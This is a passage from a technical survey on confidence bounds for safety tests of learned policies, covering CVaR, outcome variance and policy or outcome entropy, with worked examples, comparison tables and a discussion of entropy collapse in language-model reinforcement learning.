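CVaR ≤ (1 − ε/α) × (sample CVaR at tail fraction α − ε) + (ε/α) × b

The method takes the lowest-cost ε fraction of runs and replaces each of their costs with b. In the example, ε is 0.0122, or about 122 runs. The tail of 500 runs then consists of those 122 with a cost of 100, the 200 runs with a cost of 50, and about 178 with a cost of 10. Their average is 48.0, and the 122 replaced costs account for about half of it.

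The bound holds for δ up to 0.5 and requires no continuity. The upper bound depends on the largest possible cost, b, but not on the smallest, a. The original paper's discussion wrongly said that it did not depend on b, which Thomas (2020) corrects in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The errata also fix an integral in the definition of CVaR, which averaged over the wrong tail, but leave the bounds themselves unchanged. The dependence on b matters when disasters are a concern, because the bound can never be below (ε/α)b, however rarely the maximum cost is reached. A huge, rare gain does not loosen the bound, although it widens Brown's margin by increasing b − a.

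Thomas and Learned-Miller compared their bounds with Brown's on six beta distributions and a Laplace distribution. Their lower bound is provably tighter than Brown's. Their upper bound was much tighter in most cases, but neither upper bound is always better, because as α shrinks theirs grows like 1/α and Brown's only like 1/√α. The DKW-based bound adds at most (ε/α)(b − a) to the sample CVaR, so at δ = 0.05 it is never looser than Brown's when α is above about 0.073. For smaller tail fractions, Brown's bound can be better if the observed costs are far below b, which is why it gives 46.2 in the example, against 48.0 for the DKW-based bound.

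### When the DKW bound is vacuous

If α ≤ ε, the imaginary runs at cost b fill the entire tail. The bound is then b, which the user knew before collecting any data. To get anything better, the number of runs must satisfy

n > ln(1/δ) / (2α²)

At δ = 0.05, this means 600 runs for α = 0.05 and almost 15,000 for α = 0.01. Reducing δ to 0.01 instead, with α still at 0.05, raises the minimum only to about 920.

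A sample just above the minimum is of little use. With four times the minimum, the bound places half of the tail at b, so it is at least b/2 however well the policy behaved. Reducing the share at b to a tenth takes a hundred times the minimum, which is 60,000 runs at α = 0.05 and 1.5 million at α = 0.01. For small tails, Brown's upper bound becomes informative with fewer runs. If all observed costs are close to a, this takes about 410 runs at α = 0.05 and 2,050 at α = 0.01.

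### Reducing the problem to a mean

There is a simpler route that needs no confidence band. The CVaR is a minimum over x, so any particular x gives a value that is at least as large:

CVaR ≤ x + E[(X − x)⁺] / α

If the user fixes x before looking at the safety data, the only unknown on the right is the mean of the excess (X − x)⁺, which lies between 0 and b − x. An upper bound on this mean gives an upper bound on the CVaR with the same δ. Existing Seldonian algorithms can therefore enforce a CVaR limit without new statistical methods, by treating the excess as a base variable and setting g to x + E[(X − x)⁺]/α minus the limit.

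The choice of bound for the mean matters a great deal. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range b − x, and most of that range is usually empty because the excess is zero in nearly all runs. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance observed in the sample. The version by Maurer and Pontil (2009) states that, for n independent draws of a quantity with range w and sample variance V, with probability at least 1 − δ,

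true mean ≤ sample mean + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7w ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

The range now appears only in the last term, which shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. The bound is still guaranteed at every sample size, unlike one from Student's t-test.

In the example, take x = 10. The excess is 40 in 200 runs and 0 in the rest, so its sample mean is 0.8 and its sample variance is about 31.4. The two margin terms are 0.152 and 0.077. The bound on the CVaR is therefore 10 + (0.8 + 0.230)/0.05, or 30.6. This is much closer to the sample CVaR of 26 than the DKW bound of 48.0 is.

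This bound requires the user to choose x. The best choice is the VaR, which is 10 in the example, because the inequality then becomes an equality. A poor choice loosens the bound but leaves it valid. In the example, x = 0 gives 41.7, x = 30 gives 40.7 and x = 40 gives 45.8, all below the DKW result. A Seldonian algorithm can choose x by estimating the VaR from the candidate data, which leaves the safety data untouched. Keeping the lowest of many bounds computed on the safety data is valid only if the user fixes k values of x in advance and gives each a failure probability of δ/k. In the example, trying ten values that include 10 raises the bound only from 30.6 to 32.4, because the bound depends on δ through a logarithm.

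For a lower bound on the CVaR, no choice is necessary. Wang and colleagues use an argument that, converted to costs, runs as follows. Consider x equal to the true VaR, whatever that is. At most a fraction α of runs have any excess there, so for costs between 0 and 1 the variance of the excess is at most α, and Bernstein's inequality limits how far its sample average can rise above the true mean. The sample CVaR is a minimum over all x, so it cannot be higher than the value at this particular x. For one fixed policy this gives

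CVaR ≥ sample CVaR − √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (αn) ) − ln(1/δ) / (αn)

For small tail fractions α, the margin scales as 1/√α once αn is large. The distribution need not be continuous. In the example, the margin is about 0.115 of the cost range, compared with 0.245 for Brown's lower bound.

Mhammedi and colleagues obtain an upper bound that also avoids choosing x, and they too reduce the problem to a mean. They define an artificial quantity Y. If a run belongs to the true worst α fraction of outcomes, Y is its cost divided by α; otherwise it is zero. The mean of Y is exactly the CVaR. Nobody can compute Y, because the true tail is unknown, but only about αn of the sampled runs can belong to it. The sample average of Y is therefore unlikely to exceed the sample CVaR by more than a small percentage. A Bernstein-type inequality then links the sample average of Y to its mean. For costs between 0 and 1,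 and with L = ln(2/δ), the result is

CVaR ≤ sample CVaR + max{ √( 12 L · CVaR / (5αn) ), 3L/(αn) } + CVaR · ( √( L/(2αn) ) + L/(3αn) )

The CVaR appears on both sides of the inequality, so the bound is the largest value that satisfies it. The formula improves on Brown's by replacing the cost range under the first square root with the CVaR itself. If the tail is mild, the margin is small even when b is large. In the example, the formula gives 36.3.

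Their main theorem also allows the user to choose a predictor with the same data used to test it. The bound holds for every random mixture of predictors at once, but it includes an extra term that grows as the chosen mixture moves away from one fixed in advance. In principle this could replace the split into candidate and safety data, but only if each sampled case can be used to score every candidate. A simulator that replays the same random events for each candidate would allow this, but records of real insulin doses would not. The constants are also larger. With 10,000 cases and no observed losses, the bound is about 0.07b before the extra term is added.

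### A policy with a perfect record

The differences are largest when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose all 10,000 runs cost 0, although a run could cost as much as b. The sample CVaR is 0, and the methods then give these bounds at α = 0.05:

- The DKW route moves a probability of 0.0122 to b, and 0.0122/0.05 gives 0.245b.
- Brown's margin is √(5 ln 60 / 500), which gives 0.202b (after adding the tiny random amounts).
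- The fixed-x route at x = 0 gives 0.245b with Hoeffding's inequality.
- The same route with the empirical Bernstein bound gives 0.017b. The sample variance is 0, so only the term 7b ln(40)/(3 × 9,999) = 0.00086b remains, and dividing by 0.05 yields the result.
- The inequality of Mhammedi and colleagues gives 0.024b.

If the limit on the CVaR were 0.1b, an algorithm using any of the first three calculations would reject a policy with 10,000 flawless runs, while one using either of the other two would let it pass. The DKW method would need about two million flawless runs to reach 0.017b. No method with guaranteed coverage can give a bound below about 0.006b from 10,000 flawless runs.

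Even with x fixed, Hoeffding's inequality does no better than the DKW route, so fixing x is not enough by itself. Most of the improvement comes from using the variance. The table includes the earlier example and two of the seven distributions that Thomas and Learned-Miller used. Under Beta(2, 10) most costs are low and the tail is thin, while under Beta(10, 2) most costs are close to the maximum. The figures are fractions of b for n = 10,000 and α = δ = 0.05, with x always at the VaR. Those for the two beta distributions are calculated for a sample that matches the distribution exactly.

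| Costs | Sample CVaR | DKW route | Brown | Mhammedi and colleagues | Fixed x, empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.202 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Earlier example | 0.260 | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.363 | 0.306 |
| Beta(2, 10) | 0.429 | 0.582 | 0.631 | 0.564 | 0.450 |
| Beta(10, 2) | 0.978 | 0.986 | above 1 | above 1 | 0.981 |

In the last row, two of the bounds exceed the largest possible cost, so they are vacuous. The DKW route does well in that row because moving runs to b changes little when the tail is close to b. But it is weakest for policies whose tail is far below b, which are the ones a safety test is mainly meant to pass. The fixed-x route gives the lowest bound in every row, although the table makes it look slightly better than it would be in practice, where x would only be an estimate of the VaR.

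### Costs with no known maximum

All the upper bounds so far need b. Without b or some other restriction on the tail, no amount of data can give a finite upper bound on the CVaR, because the sample may miss a rare disaster of any size.

The VaR does not have this problem. With 10,000 runs, the DKW inequality implies with 95% confidence that the VaR at α = 0.05 is no higher than the 378th largest observed cost, no matter how large the costs above it are. In *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018) also bound the VaR without restricting the tail and explain that the CVaR needs such a restriction.

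The simplest restriction is to cap the cost by counting every value above b as b. All the methods above then apply, but the guarantee covers only the capped cost. This is reasonable when all costs above b are equally unacceptable. Otherwise, the cap removes the differences in severity that are the reason to use CVaR.

Another option is to assume that the probability of a large cost falls quickly as the cost grows. A cost X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, so its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It is sub-exponential if the inequality holds for all λ close enough to zero, which allows heavier tails such as that of the exponential distribution. The user has to supply σ in both cases.

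Kolla and colleagues studied these two classes, but their result does not help a safety test. It limits the chance that the sample CVaR is too high, so it gives a lower bound on the true CVaR. It also contains constants that depend on the unknown probability density near the VaR. The 2018 version of the sub-Gaussian result requires the VaR to be more than σ√(2 ln(1/α)) above the mean, which the sub-Gaussian assumption rules out.

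Mhammedi and colleagues give an upper bound with explicit constants. Let q be the cost of the αn-th worst run, rounding αn up. For sub-Gaussian costs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

CVaR ≤ sample CVaR + (σ/α) √( 2 ln(4/δ) / n ) + |q − μ| · ( √( ln(2/δ)/(2αn) ) + ln(2/δ)/(3αn) )

The paper prints a slightly smaller logarithm in the first margin term than its theorem supports. The unknown mean μ also needs a bound, which adds little to the total margin. The first margin term again grows like 1/α, but the paper conjectures that 1/√α is possible.

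If the costs are normal with standard deviation σ, the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2.06σ above the mean, while the formula with 10,000 runs gives about 2.76σ. The sub-Gaussian assumption alone gives a tighter bound of σ√(2 ln(1/α)), or 2.45σ, above the mean. With fewer than roughly 30,000 runs, the user would therefore do better to estimate only the mean and use the assumption to bound the tail. The result is then only as reliable as the value of σ, which no sample can confirm because σ describes costs too rare to appear in it.

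Heavy-tailed costs, such as financial losses or damage from accidents, may not satisfy either assumption. One then has to assume a limit on some moment, such as the average squared cost. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, Bhat and Prashanth (2019) obtained bounds under such assumptions by measuring the distance between the true and empirical distributions, but did not give explicit constants. A safety test cannot use these bounds as they stand, because without the constants they cannot be computed as numbers.

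The fixed-x route gives an explicit alternative. The excess (X − x)⁺ is never negative, so its sample average can fall far below its true mean only if rare, very large values make up much of that mean. A limit on the mean square of the excess rules this out. If that mean square is known to be at most s², then with probability at least 1 − δ,

CVaR ≤ x + (1/α) ( sample mean of the excess + s √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ) )

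For 10,000 runs that all cost 0, with x = 0, this gives 0.49s. The assumption alone gives s/√α, or 4.47s, so the data reduce the bound about ninefold. As with σ, s has to come from outside the sample, such as from the physics of the system or insurance records.

### Using runs from a different distribution

Sometimes runs of the real system are expensive but a cheaper model of it is available. Let X be the cost in the real system and Y the cost in the model. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* shows that the reasoning behind the DKW route also works here. If the CDF of Y is nowhere more than ε above the CDF of X, and neither cost can exceed b, then for α > ε

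CVaR of X at α ≤ (1 − ε/α) × (CVaR of Y at α − ε) + (ε/α) × b

The earlier bound is the special case where Y follows the empirical distribution of X and ε is the DKW margin. If the user must also estimate the CVaR of Y from runs of the model, they add the DKW margin for those runs to ε.

Runs of the model may take so little compute that the user can make the sampling margin as small as desired, but more runs don't reduce the difference between the model and the system. If their CDFs may differ by 0.01, the bound at α = 0.05 is at least 0.2b even after infinitely many runs. Once the difference reaches 0.05, the bound is vacuous.

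The paper tests the idea by replacing a mixture of five normal distributions with a single normal distribution, both cut off at −1 and 1, with α = 0.2. Computing bounds from the simpler distribution was about three times faster than estimating CVaR from the mixture. But the test estimated ε by sampling both distributions and comparing their CDFs over a set of bins. This requires samples from the mixture, which take more computation to generate, and it ignores the error in the estimate of ε, so the stated confidence does not cover the whole procedure.

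Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, apply the bounds to planning, where a system simulates possible futures before it acts. They replace a computationally demanding model of the world with a simpler one and use the bounds to discard actions that cannot be the best. They report substantial speedups with almost no loss in policy quality. In their setting, ε is at most the sum, over all steps of the run, of the expected difference between the two models' predictions for the next step, so it need not come from comparing final costs. They also restore a factor of 1/α missing from one of the 2025 lower bounds.

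This sum limits the method to short runs or very accurate models. With α = 0.05 and 20 steps, the average difference per step must be below 0.0025 for the upper bound to be informative. The calculation also needs both models in explicit form, so it can transfer a CVaR bound from a detailed simulator to a simpler one. Transferring the bound to the real world would first require bounding the difference between simulator and reality, which takes real runs.

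## How can the variance of outcomes be bounded from samples?

Enforcing a limit on variance requires an upper bound on σ², the true variance of a policy's costs, computed from n independent runs that the search did not use. The natural estimate is the sample variance V, the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean divided by n − 1. V equals σ² on average but may be lower in a particular sample, so a safety test has to add a margin. To compare the methods, suppose that 10,000 runs with costs between 0 and 1 have a sample mean of 0.5 and a sample variance of 0.01, and that δ = 0.05. For methods that also depend on the shape of the distribution, we assume the costs are roughly normal.

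The variance of outcomes measures how much the cost changes from one run to the next. It is easy to confuse with the variance of the estimated mean, which measures how uncertain we are about the average cost and equals the outcome variance σ² divided by the number of runs n. Chandak and colleagues warn against this confusion in their paper on variance estimation. Policy B from earlier, which costs 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, has an outcome variance of 99. After 10,000 runs the variance of its sample mean is only 0.0099, but the next run is as unpredictable as before. A limit on the variance of the estimated mean would therefore be useless as a behavioural constraint, because any policy could meet it with enough runs.

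*Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) proposes choosing the predictor with the lowest sum of its average loss and a multiple of √(V/n), where V is the sample variance of its losses and n is the number of samples. The second term penalises uncertainty about the average loss, so it shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, however much the predictor's losses vary. The method therefore does not impose a limit on the variance of outcomes.

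### The chi-squared interval

If the costs follow a normal distribution, (n − 1)V/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared standard normal variables. Let q be the value that such a sum falls below with probability δ. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

σ² ≤ (n − 1)V / q

In the example q is about 9,770, which gives a bound of 0.0102, barely above the sample variance.

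This result depends heavily on the costs being normally distributed. For large n, the variance of V is about σ⁴(kurtosis − 1)/n, where the kurtosis is the average fourth power of the costs' deviation from their mean, divided by σ⁴. The kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution but 98 for B, so V fluctuates about seven times as widely for B as it would for normally distributed costs with the same variance. With 10,000 runs of B, the nominal 95% bound falls below the true variance in about 41% of samples.

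Unlike Student's t-test, this interval does not become accurate as the sample grows, because the kurtosis of the costs does not depend on sample size. In small samples the interval can fail completely, because about 37% of samples of 100 runs of B contain no disaster, and in those both V and the bound are zero.

Statisticians have studied this sensitivity since at least 1929 and have proposed many corrections, as Chandak and colleagues recount. They offer the bootstrap as an approximate method. It draws many new samples from the observed runs with replacement, calculates the variance of each, and uses the spread of those variances to estimate the error. In their experiments, which used data from another policy, the bootstrap gave much tighter intervals than the guaranteed method but could fail more often than δ allows. It also cannot detect a disaster missing from the data, so resampling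 100 runs that all cost 0 always gives a variance of 0.

### A ceiling that needs no data

If every cost lies between a and b, Popoviciu's inequality gives

σ² ≤ (b − a)²/4

The variance reaches this ceiling when half the runs have cost a and the other half have cost b. For costs between 0 and 1 the ceiling is 0.25, so any upper bound of 0.25 or more is vacuous.

Knowing the mean μ lowers the upper bound on the variance to (b − μ)(μ − a). For costs between 0 and 100 with a mean of 1, the bound is 99 × 1 = 99, so B has the highest variance that these conditions allow. A test that has already bounded the mean close to the lower limit a therefore also limits the variance. In the worked example, the mean is halfway between a and b, so knowing it does not lower the bound.

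### Two averages, or one standard deviation

The first method uses the identity σ² = E[X²] − (E[X])². Both terms depend on expectations, which standard inequalities can bound from samples. For costs that are never negative, an upper bound on E[X²] and a lower bound on E[X] together give an upper bound on the variance, with each allowed to fail with probability δ/2.

In the example, the sample average of X² is 0.26. Hoeffding's inequality with a failure probability of 0.025 gives a margin of 0.0136, so E[X²] is at most 0.2736 and E[X] is at least 0.4864. The bound on the variance is 0.2736 − 0.4864², or about 0.037, which is almost four times the sample variance.

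Maurer and Pontil instead bound the standard deviation directly. For independent costs between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

σ ≤ √V + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1) )

In the example, the bound on the standard deviation is 0.1 + 0.0245 = 0.1245, and squaring it gives a variance bound of 0.0155. For outcomes in a different range [a, b], the second term is multiplied by b − a.

The proof uses a property called self-bounding. Changing the cost of a single run can lower nV by at most 1, and the squares of the largest possible reductions, one for each run, add up to at most n/(n − 1) times nV. When V is small, no single run can contribute much to it, which limits how far V can fall below σ² by chance. With m denoting the second term in the formula above, the proof first shows that σ² − V ≤ mσ, then simplifies this to the looser bound σ ≤ √V + m. Solving the quadratic exactly gives σ ≤ m/2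 + √(V + m²/4), which lowers the variance bound in the example from 0.0155 to 0.0128 at the same confidence level.

The two-average bound is looser partly because it ignores that both averages come from the same runs. If a sample contains too few high-cost runs, its average cost and average squared cost will both be too low, and subtracting the squared mean largely cancels the errors. But the calculation also allows for the average squared cost being too low while the average cost is too high. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein bound lowers the bound from 0.037 to 0.018, still above 0.0155.

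A confidence band can bound the variance without bounding the two averages separately. Within the two-sided DKW band, the CDF with the largest variance moves a probability of 0.0136 from the middle of the distribution to each end of the range, which adds about 2 × 0.0136 × 0.25 to the variance and gives a bound of 0.0168. Bounding the two averages with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 160,000 runs to match this. In their work on whole distributions, Chandak and colleagues found that, with data from another policy, the band also often needed about ten times less data than their earlier two-average method.

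### Fixing the centre

For CVaR, fixing x in advance turned the problem into bounding a single mean. The same trick works for variance. For any fixed number c,

E[(X − c)²] = σ² + (c − μ)²

The right-hand side is never below σ², so an upper bound on the average squared distance from c is also an upper bound on the variance. A Seldonian algorithm can set c to the average cost in the candidate data. An error of 0.01 in c raises the bound by only 0.0001. Only one average needs to be bounded, so its bound can use all of δ, and existing algorithms can treat that average as a base variable.

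At c = 0.5, the squared distance lies between 0 and 0.25. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a bound of 0.0131 in the example, and the empirical Bernstein bound gives 0.0106. These bounds improve on the two-average route because the quantity being averaged has a much smaller spread. For normal costs with this mean and variance, the variance of (X − 0.5)² is 0.0002, compared with 0.0102 for X².

*Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2025) develops this idea without needing separate data for the centre. Its upper bound for costs between 0 and 1 works as follows.

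1. Take the runs in order. Before each one, estimate the mean from the earlier runs alone, starting from a guess of 0.5.
2. Calculate the squared distance of the new cost from that estimate. Given the earlier runs, its expected value is σ² plus the squared error of the estimate, so it is never below σ².
3. Average these squared distances, giving each run a weight λᵢ that also depends only on earlier runs.
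4. Add a margin based on how far the squared distances have varied around their own running average.

The margin is

[ ln(1/δ) + Σ ψ(λᵢ) (dᵢ − sᵢ)² ] / Σ λᵢ

where dᵢ is the squared distance for run i, sᵢ is the estimate of the variance before that run, and ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ. The recommended weights are larger when the squared distances vary little, but never exceed ½.

As n grows, the margin approaches

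√( 2 Var[(X − μ)²] ln(1/δ) / n )

This is also the leading term that Bernstein's inequality would give if the mean and the variance of the squared deviations were known. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas call a bound with this property sharp. The margin from Maurer and Pontil's formula, converted to a variance, is about 2σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). Since Var[(X − μ)²] is at most σ²(1 − σ²), the sharp margin is at most half as large in the limit. The factor of two comes from Maurer and Pontil's final simplification, so solving the quadratic exactly also removes it.

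The table gives upper bounds for the worked example and for a policy whose 10,000 runs all had cost 0. The fixed centre is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

| Method | Sample variance 0.01 | All runs cost 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Popoviciu, no data | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two averages, Hoeffding | 0.0370 | 0.0136 |
| Two averages, empirical Bernstein | 0.0180 | 0.0010 |
| Two-sided DKW band | 0.0168 | 0.0134 |
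| Maurer and Pontil | 0.0155 | 0.0006 |
| Maurer and Pontil, quadratic solved exactly | 0.0128 | 0.0006 |
| Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas | 0.0107 | 0.0006 |
| Fixed centre, empirical Bernstein | 0.0106 | 0.0009 |
| Chi-squared (no guarantee unless costs are normal) | 0.0102 | 0 |

In the first column, the best guaranteed bounds come close to the chi-squared result without assuming that the costs are normal. In the second, the chi-squared bound of 0 is not a valid guarantee. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 in 0.03% of runs, and 0 otherwise, has about a 5% chance of showing a cost of 0 in every one of 10,000 runs, so no method with guaranteed coverage can give a bound below about 0.0003 for these data.

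Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas tested their bounds on simulated costs from uniform, Beta(2, 6) and Beta(5, 5) distributions, with 100 simulations of each. Their intervals for the standard deviation were narrower than Maurer and Pontil's in all three cases. According to the limiting formulas, the sharp margin is 8 to 11 times smaller than Maurer and Pontil's for these distributions. But none of the three has rare, extreme costs. For policy B, with its costs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the sharp margin is only about half of Maurer and Pontil's, and almost the same as theirs once the quadratic is solved exactly. The newer bound therefore helps least for policies with rare, extreme costs, which are the ones a safety test most needs to catch.

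They also tested their bounds in a simulated clinical trial, where an algorithm adjusts the share of patients receiving each treatment as it estimates the variance of outcomes. Replacing the algorithm's original variance bounds with theirs made the estimated treatment effect more accurate. In later rounds, the error could be closer to that of an algorithm given the true variances than to that of the original algorithm.

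The trial used a version of the bound that holds at every sample size at once. With this version, safety testers could keep adding runs and stop as soon as the policy passes, which an ordinary bound does not allow. The runs also don't have to be independent, as long as the mean and variance of each new cost, given the earlier runs, stay constant. A policy that keeps learning during the test would usually violate this condition.

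### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Enforcing a maximum variance requires an upper bound, which is easier to obtain than a lower bound. An error in the estimated mean can only increase the expected squared distance between outcomes and that mean, so an upper bound remains valid even if it ignores the error, but a lower bound has to subtract an allowance for it. When Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas recalculated their bounds as if the true mean were known, the upper bounds hardly changed but the lower bounds improved noticeably.

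As with CVaR, comparing a new policy with the current one also requires a lower bound for the current policy, and δ must be split between the two bounds. Maurer and Pontil's inequality has a matching lower version, σ ≥ √V − √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). In the example, it gives a lower bound of 0.0057 on the variance if it uses all of δ. So a test with 10,000 runs of each policy would be very unlikely to pass the new one, even if both had a true variance of 0.01.

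### When one extreme cost dominates

Rare, extreme costs have a large influence on the variance because deviations from the mean are squared. If ordinary runs have a standard deviation of 1 but a disaster costs 1,000 more than usual, one disaster in 10,000 runs adds about 100 to the sample variance and accounts for 99% of it.

The bound must also allow for disasters that did not occur in the sample. If costs range from 0 to 1,000 and all 10,000 runs were ordinary, Maurer and Pontil's inequality still allows a standard deviation of up to about 25, even with the quadratic solved exactly. Lowering this limit to 2 would take about 2.7 million runs without a disaster. The sharp bound has the same problem because its weights never exceed ½, which makes its margin at least 2 ln(1/δ)/n times the squared range, or 600 here.

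The variance bound grows faster with the range of costs than the CVaR bound does. If the largest possible cost is ten times higher, the smallest CVaR bound that a perfect record can support is also ten times higher, but the smallest variance bound is a hundred times higher. As with CVaR, samples can't give a finite upper bound if the largest cost is unknown and we assume nothing else about the tail.

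## How can entropy be bounded, and whose entropy is it?

A limit on policy entropy is about as easy to test as a limit on average cost. The system computes the probabilities in the entropy formula each time it acts, so only the mix of situations is unknown, and a test has to estimate an average over them. Outcome entropy is harder to bound because the probabilities themselves are unknown and a sample may miss many of the possible outcomes. As a result, one of the two bounds on outcome entropy may not exist.

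### Policy entropy as an average of known numbers

If a policy chooses among K actions, its entropy in any one situation lies between 0 and ln K and can be calculated exactly from the action probabilities. Its average entropy can be estimated by running the policy and taking the mean over the situations that arise.

A language model is a policy of this kind, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines the model's policy entropy by averaging the token entropies within each response and then averaging over responses. Each response therefore contributes one number between 0 and ln K, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ln K is 11.5 nats. For 10,000 independent responses and δ = 0.05, the margin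 is 11.5 × 0.0122, or about 0.14 nats.

The sample size is the number of independent responses. The tokens within a response depend on one another, so a response of a thousand tokens still counts once. If the test draws several responses to each prompt, it should average over the responses to the same prompt, then count prompts. The probabilities must also be the ones the system samples from. Many deployed models sharpen the distribution or discard improbable tokens before sampling, which lowers the entropy.

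How entropy is averaged also affects how it can be bounded. The formula in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) averages over all tokens in all sampled responses, which gives long responses more weight. When lengths vary, this is a ratio of two averages, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. A floor on the ratio can still be tested, because it is equivalent to requiring a single mean to be at least zero, namely the mean of each response's total entropy minus the floor times its length.

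Any such bound holds only for prompts like those in the test. In the same paper, entropy estimated on training prompts generalised well to unseen ones such as test sets. This empirical finding is encouraging, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to other prompts.

### Entropy collapse in language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how a model's entropy can fall to a very low level during this training as probability concentrates on a small set of tokens, which researchers call entropy collapse. The paper traces the collapse mainly to tokens in responses that scored better than expected, because training makes those tokens more probable. It also identifies three factors that affect entropy: the cap on how far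 one update may move a token's probability, the reuse of responses from older versions of the model, and the diversity of the training data. Models with more severe collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

Entropy collapse can make itself worse, because a model that no longer samples alternatives doesn't find better ones, and training keeps reinforcing the responses it already gives most often. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) summarises earlier theoretical work in which the loss of diversity leaves the model with less to learn from and eventually lowers its final performance.

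*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that a search agent's measured entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. The guide also describes the opposite failure, in which entropy becomes so high that the output is incoherent, so a user might want an upper bound on entropy as well as a lower one.

If those figures are in nats, the Hoeffding margin of 0.14 for 10,000 responses is twice the final entropy. A sample average of 0.070 would therefore give a negative lower bound, which is vacuous. Even the starting value of 0.188 would give a lower bound of only 0.047. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about two million responses.

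The margin is so wide because Hoeffding's inequality allows for responses with an average entropy of 11.5 nats, which would mean choosing every token uniformly from the whole vocabulary. For a floor, the user can narrow the margin by fixing a cap, say 1 nat, before looking at the safety data and counting any response above it as 1. Capping never raises the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a valid lower bound on the original mean. The range shrinks from 11.5 to 1 and the margin from 0.14 to 0.012. If no response exceeds the cap, a sample average of 0.070 gives a lower bound of 0.058.

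Capping does not work for a ceiling, because it could hide the responses that break the limit. But the empirical Bernstein bound also works well without capping. If the responses' average entropies have a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound's margin for 10,000 responses is 0.013, even with the full range of 11.5.

### Steering towards an entropy target

Some training algorithms already aim for a chosen level of entropy. The best known is soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018 and which is widely used for robots and other systems with continuous actions. It maximises reward plus a weight times the policy's entropy. In the version with an automatic weight, the user chooses a target entropy and the algorithm adjusts the weight w after each batch of data:

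w ← w + step size × (target − estimated entropy)

If the policy is less random than the target, the weight rises and randomness becomes more valuable. If it is more random, the weight falls. The usual default target is minus the number of action dimensions. For a single action between −1 and 1, this means a target of −1 nat, which is the entropy of a uniform choice over about 18% of the range. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, as explained below.)

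This method steers the policy's entropy toward a target but gives no statistical guarantee that the policy reaches it. The algorithm adjusts the weight using an estimate from one batch, with no margin for sampling error. The batch usually contains situations that older versions of the policy encountered, and the policy changes again with the next update. If the entropy is still below the target when training ends, the algorithm returns the policy anyway. The target can help in the search for a candidate policy by making it more likely that the candidate is random enough. A guarantee would require a separate test of the finished policy on new data.

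### What an average hides

Very different policies can have an average entropy of 0.07 nats, and all of them would satisfy a floor of 0.05 on the average. One policy might choose between two actions with equal probability in 10% of situations and be fully predictable in the other 90%. Another might pick its second choice 1.3% of the time in every situation. A language model could reach the same average by choosing uniformly from its whole vocabulary at 0.6% of tokens and being fully predictable at the rest.

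Training methods for language models already treat tokens differently depending on their entropy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies low-entropy tokens that are vulnerable to collapse and limits how far training can move their probabilities. According to *Flexible Entropy Control*, earlier work found that updating a model on its high-entropy tokens alone improved performance more efficiently, especially in larger models. This suggests that a few decisions in a response matter far more than the rest, and an average over all tokens gives them little weight.

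A user who cares about this can constrain a proportion instead, for example by requiring that at least 30% of responses have an average entropy above 0.05. Each response then scores 0 or 1, so the Hoeffding margin for 10,000 responses is 0.012 whatever the vocabulary size, and the DKW inequality extends the bound to every threshold at once. To account for differences between tokens within a response, the user can score each response by the share of its tokens whose entropy exceeds a threshold. This share also lies between 0 and 1, so the same Hoeffding margin applies.

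Token entropy may also not measure the variety that the user wants. The token entropies in a response add up, so if every response has 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.07 nats, the entropy of the whole text is 35 nats. That equals the entropy of a uniform choice among about 10¹⁵ texts, yet all of those texts could give the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by applying the entropy formula to the meanings of responses. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy* orders training questions from low to high semantic entropy. But the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, which are too many to list. It has to be estimated from samples, so semantic entropy is a form of outcome entropy.

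### Outcome entropy with a fixed list of outcomes

Suppose each run ends in one of K outcomes with unknown probabilities. The plug-in estimate of the outcomes' entropy replaces each probability with the share of runs that had that outcome. It also works for the entropy of the situations a policy visits, if there is a fixed list of them. Yang trains policies to maximise this entropy while limiting safety costs, as preparation for later tasks. Because complex situations have no short list, his algorithm uses an estimator that does not require a model of each situation's probability.

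The plug-in estimate is too low on average, unless one outcome is certain. A sample may miss rare outcomes altogether, and chance differences between the observed shares make the distribution look less even than it is. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, shows that for n independent runs the average shortfall is at most

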